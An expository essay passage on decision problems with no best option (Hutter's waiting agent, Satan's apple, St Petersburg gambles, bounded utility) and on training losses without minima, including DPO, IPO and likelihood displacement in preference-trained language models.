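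A reinforcement learning agent can have the same problem. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that gets a single reward when it first takes a certain action, and the reward is larger the longer it has waited. If we number the steps from 1, acting at step n gives a reward of n/(n + 1). Waiting always increases the reward, for example from 0.75 at step 3 to 0.8 at step 4, so an agent with a lifespan of 100 steps should act at step 100. For longer lifespans the best step to act is later, and in the limit the agent never acts and gets zero reward, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

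Never acting is the worst plan available, so maximising does not recommend it. An agent ends up never acting because it asks at every step whether a later step would give a higher reward. Predicting its own future choices does not help. If it expects to act at some later step, it should wait, and if it expects never to act later, it should act now. No pattern of choices satisfies both conditions. If the agent acts at step 10, it must never act from step 11 on, but an agent at step 11 that will never act later should act immediately.

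A planner can also wait forever when it looks only finitely many steps ahead. Suppose Hutter's agent always looks two steps ahead. At step 1 it compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Each comparison has a best option, but the agent never collects a reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) works through a similar case and describes it as the worst kind of behaviour that a constant horizon can produce. It also notes that people use constant horizons in many kinds of problems, including game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead.

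The standard cure is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the reward for acting at step n is worth 0.9ⁿ × n/(n + 1) from the start:

| Step | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 |

Step 3 is now the best time to act. Waiting from step 2 to step 3 raises the reward by 12.5%, enough to offset the discount, but waiting from step 3 to step 4 raises it by only 6.7%. The agent still prefers to act when it reaches step 3, because the discount for another step of delay reduces the reward by the same fraction as it did at the start.

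Discounting solves this problem only if the reward grows slowly enough. If a wine became 20% better every year, then with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, its discounted value would still rise by 8% a year, so no year would be the best.

Discounting also makes the agent in the table settle for 0.75 when it could have had 0.99. A discount of 0.999 would make it wait until step 31 and collect 0.97, but somebody has to choose the discount, and no choice suits every task. Hutter points out that an agent with a discount of 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. A discounting agent trying to find the best of several slot machines may settle permanently on a worse one, because the benefit of learning more comes too late to count.

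Hutter suggests a discount that falls more slowly as time passes, such as 1/k² for step k. An agent with this discount looks further ahead as it gets older, in proportion to its age, and does not change its mind about its plans. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k probably don't plan much more than k years ahead. The average reward, which Murphy offers as an alternative to discounting, would not help. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that changing finitely many rewards does not affect an infinite average. An agent could therefore do anything for its first million steps and still have the best possible average.

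Learning can create the same difficulty, since an agent can always find out more before using what it knows. In an example from *Exploration Unbound* (2024), an agent discovers a hidden string of digits one at a time. At any point it can use the digits it has or give up some reward to look for the next one. Over a long enough period, it would always earn more by finding more digits before it stops exploring, so no policy that eventually stops exploring is optimal.

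An agent could relax the requirement to choose the best option instead of changing the objective by discounting. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers someone who can have any whole number of dollars just by naming it, and who values each dollar equally. No choice is best, so Meacham lets the agent choose any option that is good enough. An option is good enough if its value is within some tiny distance of the supremum of the options' values or, if there is no supremum, if its value is at least some very large amount.

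Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, think that the problem differs depending on whether value has an upper bound. Suppose God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life levels off towards a ceiling, "pick a very large number" is useful advice, because it gets you almost all the value available. If value grows in proportion to the years lived, there is no limit to how much more you could have had, whatever you choose. Two years are still better than one, but any threshold for "large enough" is arbitrary. A designer can make a machine stop by setting such a threshold, but the objective doesn't determine where to set it.

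### Satan's apple

In the wine example, the agent gets nothing because it never acts. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an agent that acts at every opportunity and gains something each time, but still ends up with a disastrous outcome.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half of the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth -10. Satan offers her the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes.

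If Eve is going to take only finitely many other pieces, taking the first adds 1/2 and doesn't get her expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, and the first piece still adds 1/2. So she should take it whatever she does later. The same argument works for every other piece. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

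Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails if Eve has to decide on the whole set of pieces at once. They compare her decision to choosing clothes for a party. If your green trousers go better than your other trousers with everything you own, you should wear them. This reasoning works because you have finitely many outfits, so one must be best, and any outfit with other trousers could be improved by switching to the green ones. Eve has no best set of pieces, so the same reasoning does not apply to her. Taking the first million pieces would be a good choice, and so would taking the first two million.

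The question is harder if Eve decides about one piece at a time. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but the next piece will still look like a pure gain then. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve believes her present choice has no effect on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and lose Eden. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom gives good advice about one piece, although following all of their advice ruins her.

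In their view, Eve lacks a way to bind herself, meaning to commit irrevocably to a plan. With that ability, she could fix her choice at a million pieces. An agent without it may suffer, but they do not count this as a failure of rationality. The commitment has to be extremely reliable, though. If Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each piece, independent of the others, she would be certain to slip infinitely often.

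Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her success there does not excuse the decision rule for its results in the original problem. The excuse would be reasonable if every rule led to disaster without binding, but Meacham gives one that doesn't. It evaluates whole strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and values, and requires her at each moment to act as a good strategy prescribes. An agent following this rule may stop at a million pieces, even without the power to commit. The rule has odd results elsewhere. It would tell an alcoholic to go to a bar, even if the alcoholic expects to give in and drink, because the strategy of going and not drinking is better than staying at home.

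I think Meacham is right that standard decision theory gets some of the blame.

The dispute matters less for a machine than for Eve, though, because a designer can build in either a reliable commitment or a different rule.

The example also weakens the money-pump arguments of the last section. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) describes a family of such cases. In each, a series of choices keeps improving, but the choice at the limit is far worse than the trend suggests. The agents are open to money pumps even though their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that if no solution to these cases works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

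### Gambles without a value

Eve knows exactly what each set of pieces would bring her. When outcomes are uncertain, an objective with no upper bound causes a further problem, because a single option may have no expected value to compare with the others.

The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. For an agent that values every dollar equally, the expected value is

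½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. If the game stops after n flips, it is worth exactly $n. The finite-universe objection works well here, since a casino with a trillion dollars can cover only about 40 flips, and a ticket for its game is worth about $40.

With no such limit, the ticket has no fair price. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows this with an imaginary buyer, Lin. The ticket is worth more than $n to Lin for every n, because it is better than the version that stops after n flips. But an infinite amount of money would be too much to pay, because the ticket always pays out a finite amount. No price is above every finite amount but below an infinite one, so inventing new kinds of infinite number to serve as utilities does not help.

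Values without a ceiling also allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee devised one that Arntzenius and colleagues retell. This time a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the bets pay as follows, in dollars:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets, without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
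| Toss 2 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +45 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Bet 1 has an expected value of $1.50, bet 2 of $0.25, and bet 3 of $0.125, and every later bet also has a positive expected value. The first ten have a combined expected value of just under $2. But anyone who takes all the bets is certain to lose a dollar, because each win comes with a slightly larger loss on the next bet.

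Arntzenius and colleagues treat this case like the apple. No set of bets is best, and a sensible gambler would take a large finite number of them. They conclude that a Dutch book with infinitely many bets does not show that the gambler is irrational, so this one cannot show that values with no upper limit are irrational. They also think such values can be coherent. Their example is Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough.

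Russell and Isaacs have a case that this defence does not cover. Lin holds a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 plus another such ticket, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. The ride there and back costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid. Lin had only three possible plans, and staying at home was clearly better than what she did. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who defends the ordinary axioms with money pumps cannot excuse Lin by saying she merely lacked the ability to bind herself, because that would equally excuse agents who violate those axioms.

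### Agents that consider every possibility

An agent with sufficiently broad beliefs meets gambles like the St Petersburg game everywhere, even though nobody offers the game itself. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) proves this for an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. AIXI, a well-known theoretical model of a perfectly general learning agent, is one example. The paper assumes that the agent's utility depends on what it perceives and that a program can find perceptions with utility above any given level. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined.

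The proof compares how fast the agent's probabilities shrink with how fast the possible utilities grow. Along the list of programs, the probabilities shrink at a rate that a computer can calculate, for example by half each time. The utilities grow faster, because the largest number that the first n programs can output eventually exceeds any computable function of n. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge. Evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these environments agree with everything the agent has seen so far and differ only in what comes next. As a result, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between any two policies, even for an ordinary decision.

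De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, though whether that works would depend on the function. It could also have a utility function that no program can compute, or one with both an upper and a lower bound, which de Blanc calls the simplest approach. The theorem does not apply to the factory agent if its forecasts cover only finitely many outcomes, and no existing system calculates expected utility over all programs. The theorem mainly rules out one tempting design, an agent that gives every possibility some weight and pursues a quantity without limit.

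### A gamble that is better than itself

The trouble extends beyond expected utility to other theories of choice. AI alignment researchers have discussed an argument that shows this without using a utility function or even assuming that the agent can compare every pair of options.

1. Take a series of prizes, starting with nothing, such that the agent would always swap a prize for an even chance of the next one (and nothing otherwise). Prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would do, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 9 is more than 3.
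2. Let G be a gamble that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the prize worth 1 with probability 1/4, the prize worth 3 with probability 1/8, the prize worth 9 with probability 1/16, and so on.
3. Improve every outcome of G. Replace nothing with an even chance of 1, replace 1 with an even chance of 3, replace 3 with an even chance of 9, and continue up the series. By step 1, the agent prefers each replacement to the original, so it should prefer the new gamble to G.
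4. Work out the odds of the new gamble. The prize worth 1 has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the prize worth 3 has 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the prize worth 9 has 1/16. The remaining 1/2 is the chance of nothing. These are the odds of G.

So the agent prefers G to itself, which is impossible. To avoid the contradiction, we must give up the endless series of prizes, the principle that improving every outcome improves a gamble, or the assumption that the agent has preferences about gambles like G at all.

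The problem gets worse if losses can also grow without limit. Suppose a gamble gives +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Pairing the outcomes from the start gives 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, then 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative, so the gamble looks worse than nothing. Counting the first outcome alone gives +1/2, and pairing the rest gives −3/4 + 9/8 = +3/8, followed by more positive pairs, so the same gamble looks better than nothing.

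Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it ranks an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large payoff above any sure thing, however good. They construct a generalised St Petersburg gamble that such a theory ranks above every one of the gamble's possible outcomes. Whatever the outcome, an agent following the theory would rather play again than keep the prize.

### Restricting the gambles

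Someone who wants to keep a utility function with no upper bound can exclude gambles like G. The simplest restriction is to allow only gambles with finitely many outcomes. A looser one allows infinitely many outcomes as long as the probabilities shrink fast enough for the expected utility to be finite. Under either restriction, mixing two allowed gambles gives another allowed gamble, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms still make sense, and everyday decisions don't change.

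The restriction is hard to justify. An agent's probabilities should reflect its evidence, and the evidence does not become stronger because the agent cares more about an outcome. Ruling out a St Petersburg gamble requires giving it a probability of exactly zero. If an agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that someone will give it such a gamble for free, its prospects have infinite expected value, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. De Blanc's theorem shows that a very natural set of beliefs for a general learner violates the restriction. One could lower the probability of any hypothesis in which the agent's choices affect an enormous number of people, in proportion to that number, but there is no settled account of why a rational agent should always do so.

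Ignoring tiny probabilities is another old idea, and Beckstead and Thomas explain why the usual version fails. In that version, the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below some threshold. But ten more years of happy life can be described as a single outcome with a probability of one half, or as billions of outcomes, one for each way those years could go, all below the threshold. Whether the agent cares about the ten years depends on how finely it describes them. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But near the threshold, an agent using that version would prefer a slightly higher chance of saving one life to a slightly lower chance of saving any number of lives.

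### What a ceiling costs

A utility function with both a ceiling and a floor avoids all of these divergent sums because its expected value is always finite. With only a ceiling, the expected value could still be minus infinity. Beckstead and Thomas show what an agent gives up by having the ceiling.

In one thought experiment, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

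Each trade looked like an improvement, but making all of them was a terrible idea. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, some trade along the way is not an improvement, because no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny increase in risk. The third response is to deny transitivity, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one. Without a ceiling, for any probability p, some prize is worth more than 1/p times as much as the sure thing, so the agent prefers a chance p of winning that prize.

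For example, suppose we replace the factory's count objective with n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A million clips score about 0.999001. An agent sure of getting a million would refuse any gamble with a 0.1% chance of leaving it with none, however many clips it might otherwise get, because the gamble's expected score is less than 0.999. This seems reasonable for paperclips but is harder to accept when the units are lives saved.

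Beckstead and Thomas give other examples of the cost:

- **Risk.** Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come close to the ceiling. A coin toss offers that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss offers 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent may choose the first, because the extra second matters more to it than the additional years.
- **Distant events.** If a great many good lives existed long ago in remote galaxies, the total may already be near the ceiling. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have almost no value, because of events that nobody can influence.
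- **Unlikely theories.** In a utopia with a long and happy history, the total is again near the ceiling, unless the historians have covered up a terrible past. The agent may prefer to help a few people only if the cover-up is real, which is almost certainly false, than to help everyone alive if it is not.

The last two depend on what the utility function counts. A factory agent scored only on its own output would ignore remote galaxies, but an agent meant to promote human welfare in general might have to consider them.

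A ceiling is also difficult to keep under moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent maximises a weighted sum of ethical theories' utilities, such as Eckersley's mixture of total and average welfare. If any of the theories has no ceiling, the sum has none either, however small that theory's weight. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The agent could instead follow the theory it thinks most likely, but it would then ignore all the others, even when they agree with one another.

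Beckstead and Thomas find all three responses hard to accept and call the result a paradox. The choice seems easier for a machine's designer than it is in ethics. An agent with a utility ceiling sometimes turns down a gamble that a wiser agent would take, but an agent without one may be unable to rank its options or may stake everything on a remote chance. A ceiling does not by itself give the agent a best option, because n/(n + 1,000) rises with every clip, so an agent that can always make another can always raise its score. A later section covers whether a ceiling makes a system safer.

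## Training losses that never reach their minimum

Engineers routinely and successfully train models with losses that have no minimum. For example, the standard classification loss has no minimum whenever the model can classify all its training examples correctly.

Suppose the paperclip factory trains a classifier to tell good clips from bent ones. A camera gives each clip a measurement x, and the training data are one good clip with x = 1 and one bent clip with x = −1. The classifier has one parameter, w, and gives each clip a probability σ(wx) of being good, where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, averaged over the clips. Here both clips contribute the same amount, so the loss, called the logistic loss, is

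log(1 + e^(−w))

The loss is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. Any positive w already sorts both clips correctly, but a larger w always gives a lower loss. The loss gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, just as a function can approach a supremum it never attains. In the wire example, by contrast, the squared error rose again once w passed 10.

One awkward example is enough to give the loss a minimum. If the data also include a good clip with x = −1, perhaps because the lens was dirty, then raising w increases the loss on that clip. The total loss is lowest at w = 0.69, where the classifier is 67% sure of each answer and gets two out of three right. But a large network often has more parameters than training examples, so it can usually fit the awkward examples too, and then its loss has no minimum.

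When a training loss has no minimum, the weights keep growing, but slowly. In the two-clip example, the gradient is −1/(1 + e^w), which shrinks as w grows, so w grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a learning rate of 1 and a start at zero, w reaches 5 after about 150 steps, 10 after about 22,000 and 20 after about 485 million.

### Where the weights go

Real classifiers have many parameters, or weights. The simplest kind multiplies each measurement of a clip by its own weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total decides the category. With two measurements per clip, we can draw the clips as dots and the classifier as a straight line separating the good clips from the bent ones. Doubling every weight leaves the line unchanged but raises the classifier's confidence in every answer.

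Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where training takes such a classifier. They assume that some line separates the training examples perfectly and that the learning rate is fixed and small enough. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed list of weights and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights therefore grow without limit, as in the two-clip example, but their direction settles on that of ŵ. This is the separator with the widest margin, meaning the line whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible.

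The margin affects training even though it isn't written into the loss, because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. Suppose one clip has a score of 1 and another, further from the line, has a score of 2. Their influences are roughly e⁻¹ and e⁻², so the nearer clip has 2.7 times as much influence. If the weights are ten times larger, the influences are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, and the nearer clip has 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest clips affect the line, and gradient descent moves it away from them.

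The limit is the same from any starting point, but it depends on the algorithm. When Soudry and colleagues used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, it converged to a different line. Their proof extends to more than two categories, but it covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when only one layer is trained.

The direction also converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/log t. The line can therefore still be improving when the loss is already tiny, which is one reason to keep training after the classifier gets every training example right.

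### Accuracy and confidence

To see the effect in a real network, Soudry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested it on photographs not used in training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Size of weights | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
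| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on new photographs as training went on, yet its loss on them more than doubled. The clip classifier shows how both can happen. Suppose it sees 100 new clips, all with x = 1 or x = −1, and sorts 91 of them correctly. It sorts the same 91 correctly at every positive w, but its confidence changes:

| w | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Average loss |
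|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 91% | 0.40 |
| 2.31 | 91% | 91% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% | 0.90 |

At w = 2.31 the classifier is calibrated, meaning it is right as often as its stated probabilities imply. At larger w it is overconfident, and the loss on its nine mistakes keeps growing as w increases.

Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to use the held-out error rate rather than the held-out loss to decide when to stop training. That is good advice if the factory only needs a category for each clip. If it sends doubtful clips to a human inspector, a classifier that is 99.995% sure of everything is useless, and the rising loss correctly indicates a problem.

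Accuracy can suffer too when the labels are noisy. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied classifiers with at least as many weights as examples, on problems where even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong. They proved that if training stops at the right time, the stated probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows. If training continues forever, the loss on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error never falls below a fixed amount. For one class of problems, they showed that a classifier trained until it fits every label can need exponentially more data to become accurate than one whose training stops early. In their simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 weights, the error rate on new data rose once the classifier began to fit all the labels. The photographs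 in CIFAR-10 have fairly clean labels, which probably explains why longer training helped there.

### Preferences that look unanimous

Developers use the same loss to train language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on human comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. This is simpler and takes less compute, and the developers of Llama 3 and OLMo, among others, adopted it.

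DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. For two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling:

new odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have grown. Then r(A) − r(B) = βh, and we can put βh into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward gap. For a comparison that A won, the loss is

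−log σ(βh) = log(1 + e^(−βh))

This loss has the same form as the clip classifier's, with βh in place of w. It keeps falling as h rises, so training pushes the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one towards infinity.

A stronger penalty (a larger β) doesn't prevent this. The loss falls to 0.0067 when βh = 5, which requires the odds to grow by a factor of 148 at β = 1 but only 1.65 at β = 10. In both cases, raising the odds further lowers the loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the odds grow without limit for every positive β if each answer appears in only one comparison and the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. They write that β can limit how fast training approaches this end point but cannot change it.

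Disagreement between raters would restore a minimum, as the awkward clip did. If 80% of a large group prefer A, the average loss is lowest at βh = log 4 = 1.39. A model that started with even odds then moves to 80/20 at β = 1 but only to 53/47 at β = 10, so a stronger penalty keeps it closer to its starting odds. But preference datasets usually contain one judgement per pair, or a few at most. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in so little data. With three independent raters per pair, all three would choose A about half the time.

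Training with a separate reward model should have this problem too, since that model uses the same loss and its best scores for a unanimous comparison are infinitely far apart. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite so that the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### A finite target

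Azar and colleagues trace the divergence to how DPO values preferences. In effect, it maximises the log-odds of being preferred, log(p/(1 − p)), minus the KL penalty. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%, and reaching 100% has infinite value.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability p itself, which can't exceed 1. This leads to a squared loss for each comparison:

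(h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when h equals 1/(2β) and rises on both sides, like the squared error in the wire example. At β = 1 the target is h = 0.5, so a model that started with even odds moves to 62/38. The same model moves to 51/49 at β = 10 and to 99.3/0.7 at β = 0.1. The penalty strength β now determines where training ends, even if the raters were unanimous.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three answers, where each pair was compared once and one answer won both its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave that answer nearly all the probability at every penalty strength they tried. IPO kept the three probabilities close to the reference model's when the penalty was strong.

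*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of fixed targets. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, IPO can reach zero loss without reversing the ranking. For example, if the rejected answer is three times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, IPO at β = 1 reaches zero loss after dividing that ratio by 1.65, which leaves the rejected answer 1.8 times as likely.

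*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a more basic criticism, that IPO controls the ratio of two probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives each the same probability, and the data compare only the first two. At β = 1, the loss is zero for a model that gives them 33%, 20% and 47%, and also for one that gives them 0.33%, 0.20% and 99.47%. Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix and prove that IPO has a single best policy only if the comparisons cover every answer the model could give, which they never do for a language model.

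### When the chosen answer loses too

DPO has the same blind spot, and the pull towards infinite odds makes it worse. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate it with a model that gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and a single comparison in which B beat A. Take two ways in which training might end, with β = 1:

| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (unseen) | DPO loss |
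|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Sensible result | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Bad result | 0.01% | 3% | 96.99% | 0.0025 |

The bad result has a far lower loss, even though the chosen answer has become ten times less likely and the model nearly always gives an answer that nobody rated.

The rejected answer causes this. B can raise the odds only by a limited factor, because a probability cannot rise above 1, whereas A can raise them without limit by shrinking towards zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a related argument, that the rejected answer can dominate training because the logarithm is steepest near zero. Measurements in *ACPO* (2026) fit this account. After DPO training on a model that handles images and text, the implicit reward (the quantity that stands in for r) was about +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones.

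In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen answers during training. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. An update moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference may have little to do with the meaning of either.

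They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the comparison were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and probability shifted to answers that complied. Training only on the 5% of comparisons with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

Displacement is often harmless, since probability may move to answers that are as good as the chosen one. Im and colleagues offer another reason why DPO can improve a model while making the chosen answers less likely. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probabilities of most tokens changed little, but many answers contained a token that had become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely. One such token is enough to make a whole answer much less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens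 barely change.

Longer training makes serious damage more likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. The DPO-trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely in every later epoch too.

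The most extreme recent case is in *GroupDPO* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO. The model averaged 38.2 on a set of mathematics tests at checkpoint 200 and scored 0 on every one at checkpoint 1,139. Training with the same β and an added term that directly raises the likelihood of answers gave an average of 46.5 at checkpoint 1,139.

### Weight penalties, early stopping and softer labels

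The oldest remedy is a weight penalty, which adds to the loss a term that grows with the size of the weights. In the two-clip example, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss has a minimum, but its location depends on λ. It is at w = 3.4 when λ = 0.01 and at w = 5.2 when λ = 0.001.

Early stopping leaves the loss alone and ends training before the weights get too large. Wu and colleagues showed that the two remedies are related. For a broad class of losses, they compared t steps of gradient descent from zero with a weight penalty of λ = 1/(learning rate × t). The two lists of weights differ in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. In the clip example, 150 steps take w to about 5, while the matching penalty gives 3.7. (Their best stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody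 knows, so in practice engineers watch performance on held-out data.)

A single stopping time may not suit everything a language model has to learn. Fisch and colleagues show in a simplified model that the chosen answer loses probability fastest when it resembles the rejected one. If training stops early enough to protect those pairs, the model learns too little from pairs with clearer differences. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar conflict between tasks. Performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data and declined with training past the peak.

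Label smoothing replaces each certain training label with a slightly uncertain one. If the clip classifier's target is 95% instead of 100%, its loss is lowest at w = log 19 ≈ 2.9. In DPO, recording each winner as preferred with 90% probability puts the minimum at βh = log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the best h again depends on β. The drawback is that every comparison gets the same uncertainty, including those on which all raters would agree. Fisch and colleagues avoid this by training a separate reward model and then training the language model to match the reward model's score gaps, which gives every pair its own finite target.

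Softer labels still constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. To control the probabilities themselves, Im and colleagues add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, after adjusting for their length. In the three-answer example, the penalty would be large for the bad result, where the combined probability falls from 70% to 3%. Adding the penalty raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, and by more than 9% on general benchmarks, both in relative terms.

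A remedy can leave the loss without a minimum. Pipano and colleagues designed a loss called SquaredPO that in effect strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. The loss still keeps decreasing as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But it now strongly pushes a chosen answer's probability back up if it has fallen, and raising that probability beyond about 2.7 times its reference value doesn't reduce the loss further. After four epochs on the Reddit task, the SquaredPO model won 51.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 34.7% for DPO, although DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch.

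IPO does have a minimum, but Razin and colleagues still found displacement when they used it in place of DPO. A minimum is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Engineers almost never train a large model to a minimum anyway, so the result depends on how the model changes as the loss falls and on when they stop training.

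## When the written objective omits part of what was meant

The engineers in the last section could stop training in time because they watched a better measure than the loss, such as mistakes on new photographs or comparisons of summaries. Knowing when to stop is harder when the objective omits something its designers care about and nobody measures it separately. The score keeps improving, but past some point further improvement does harm.

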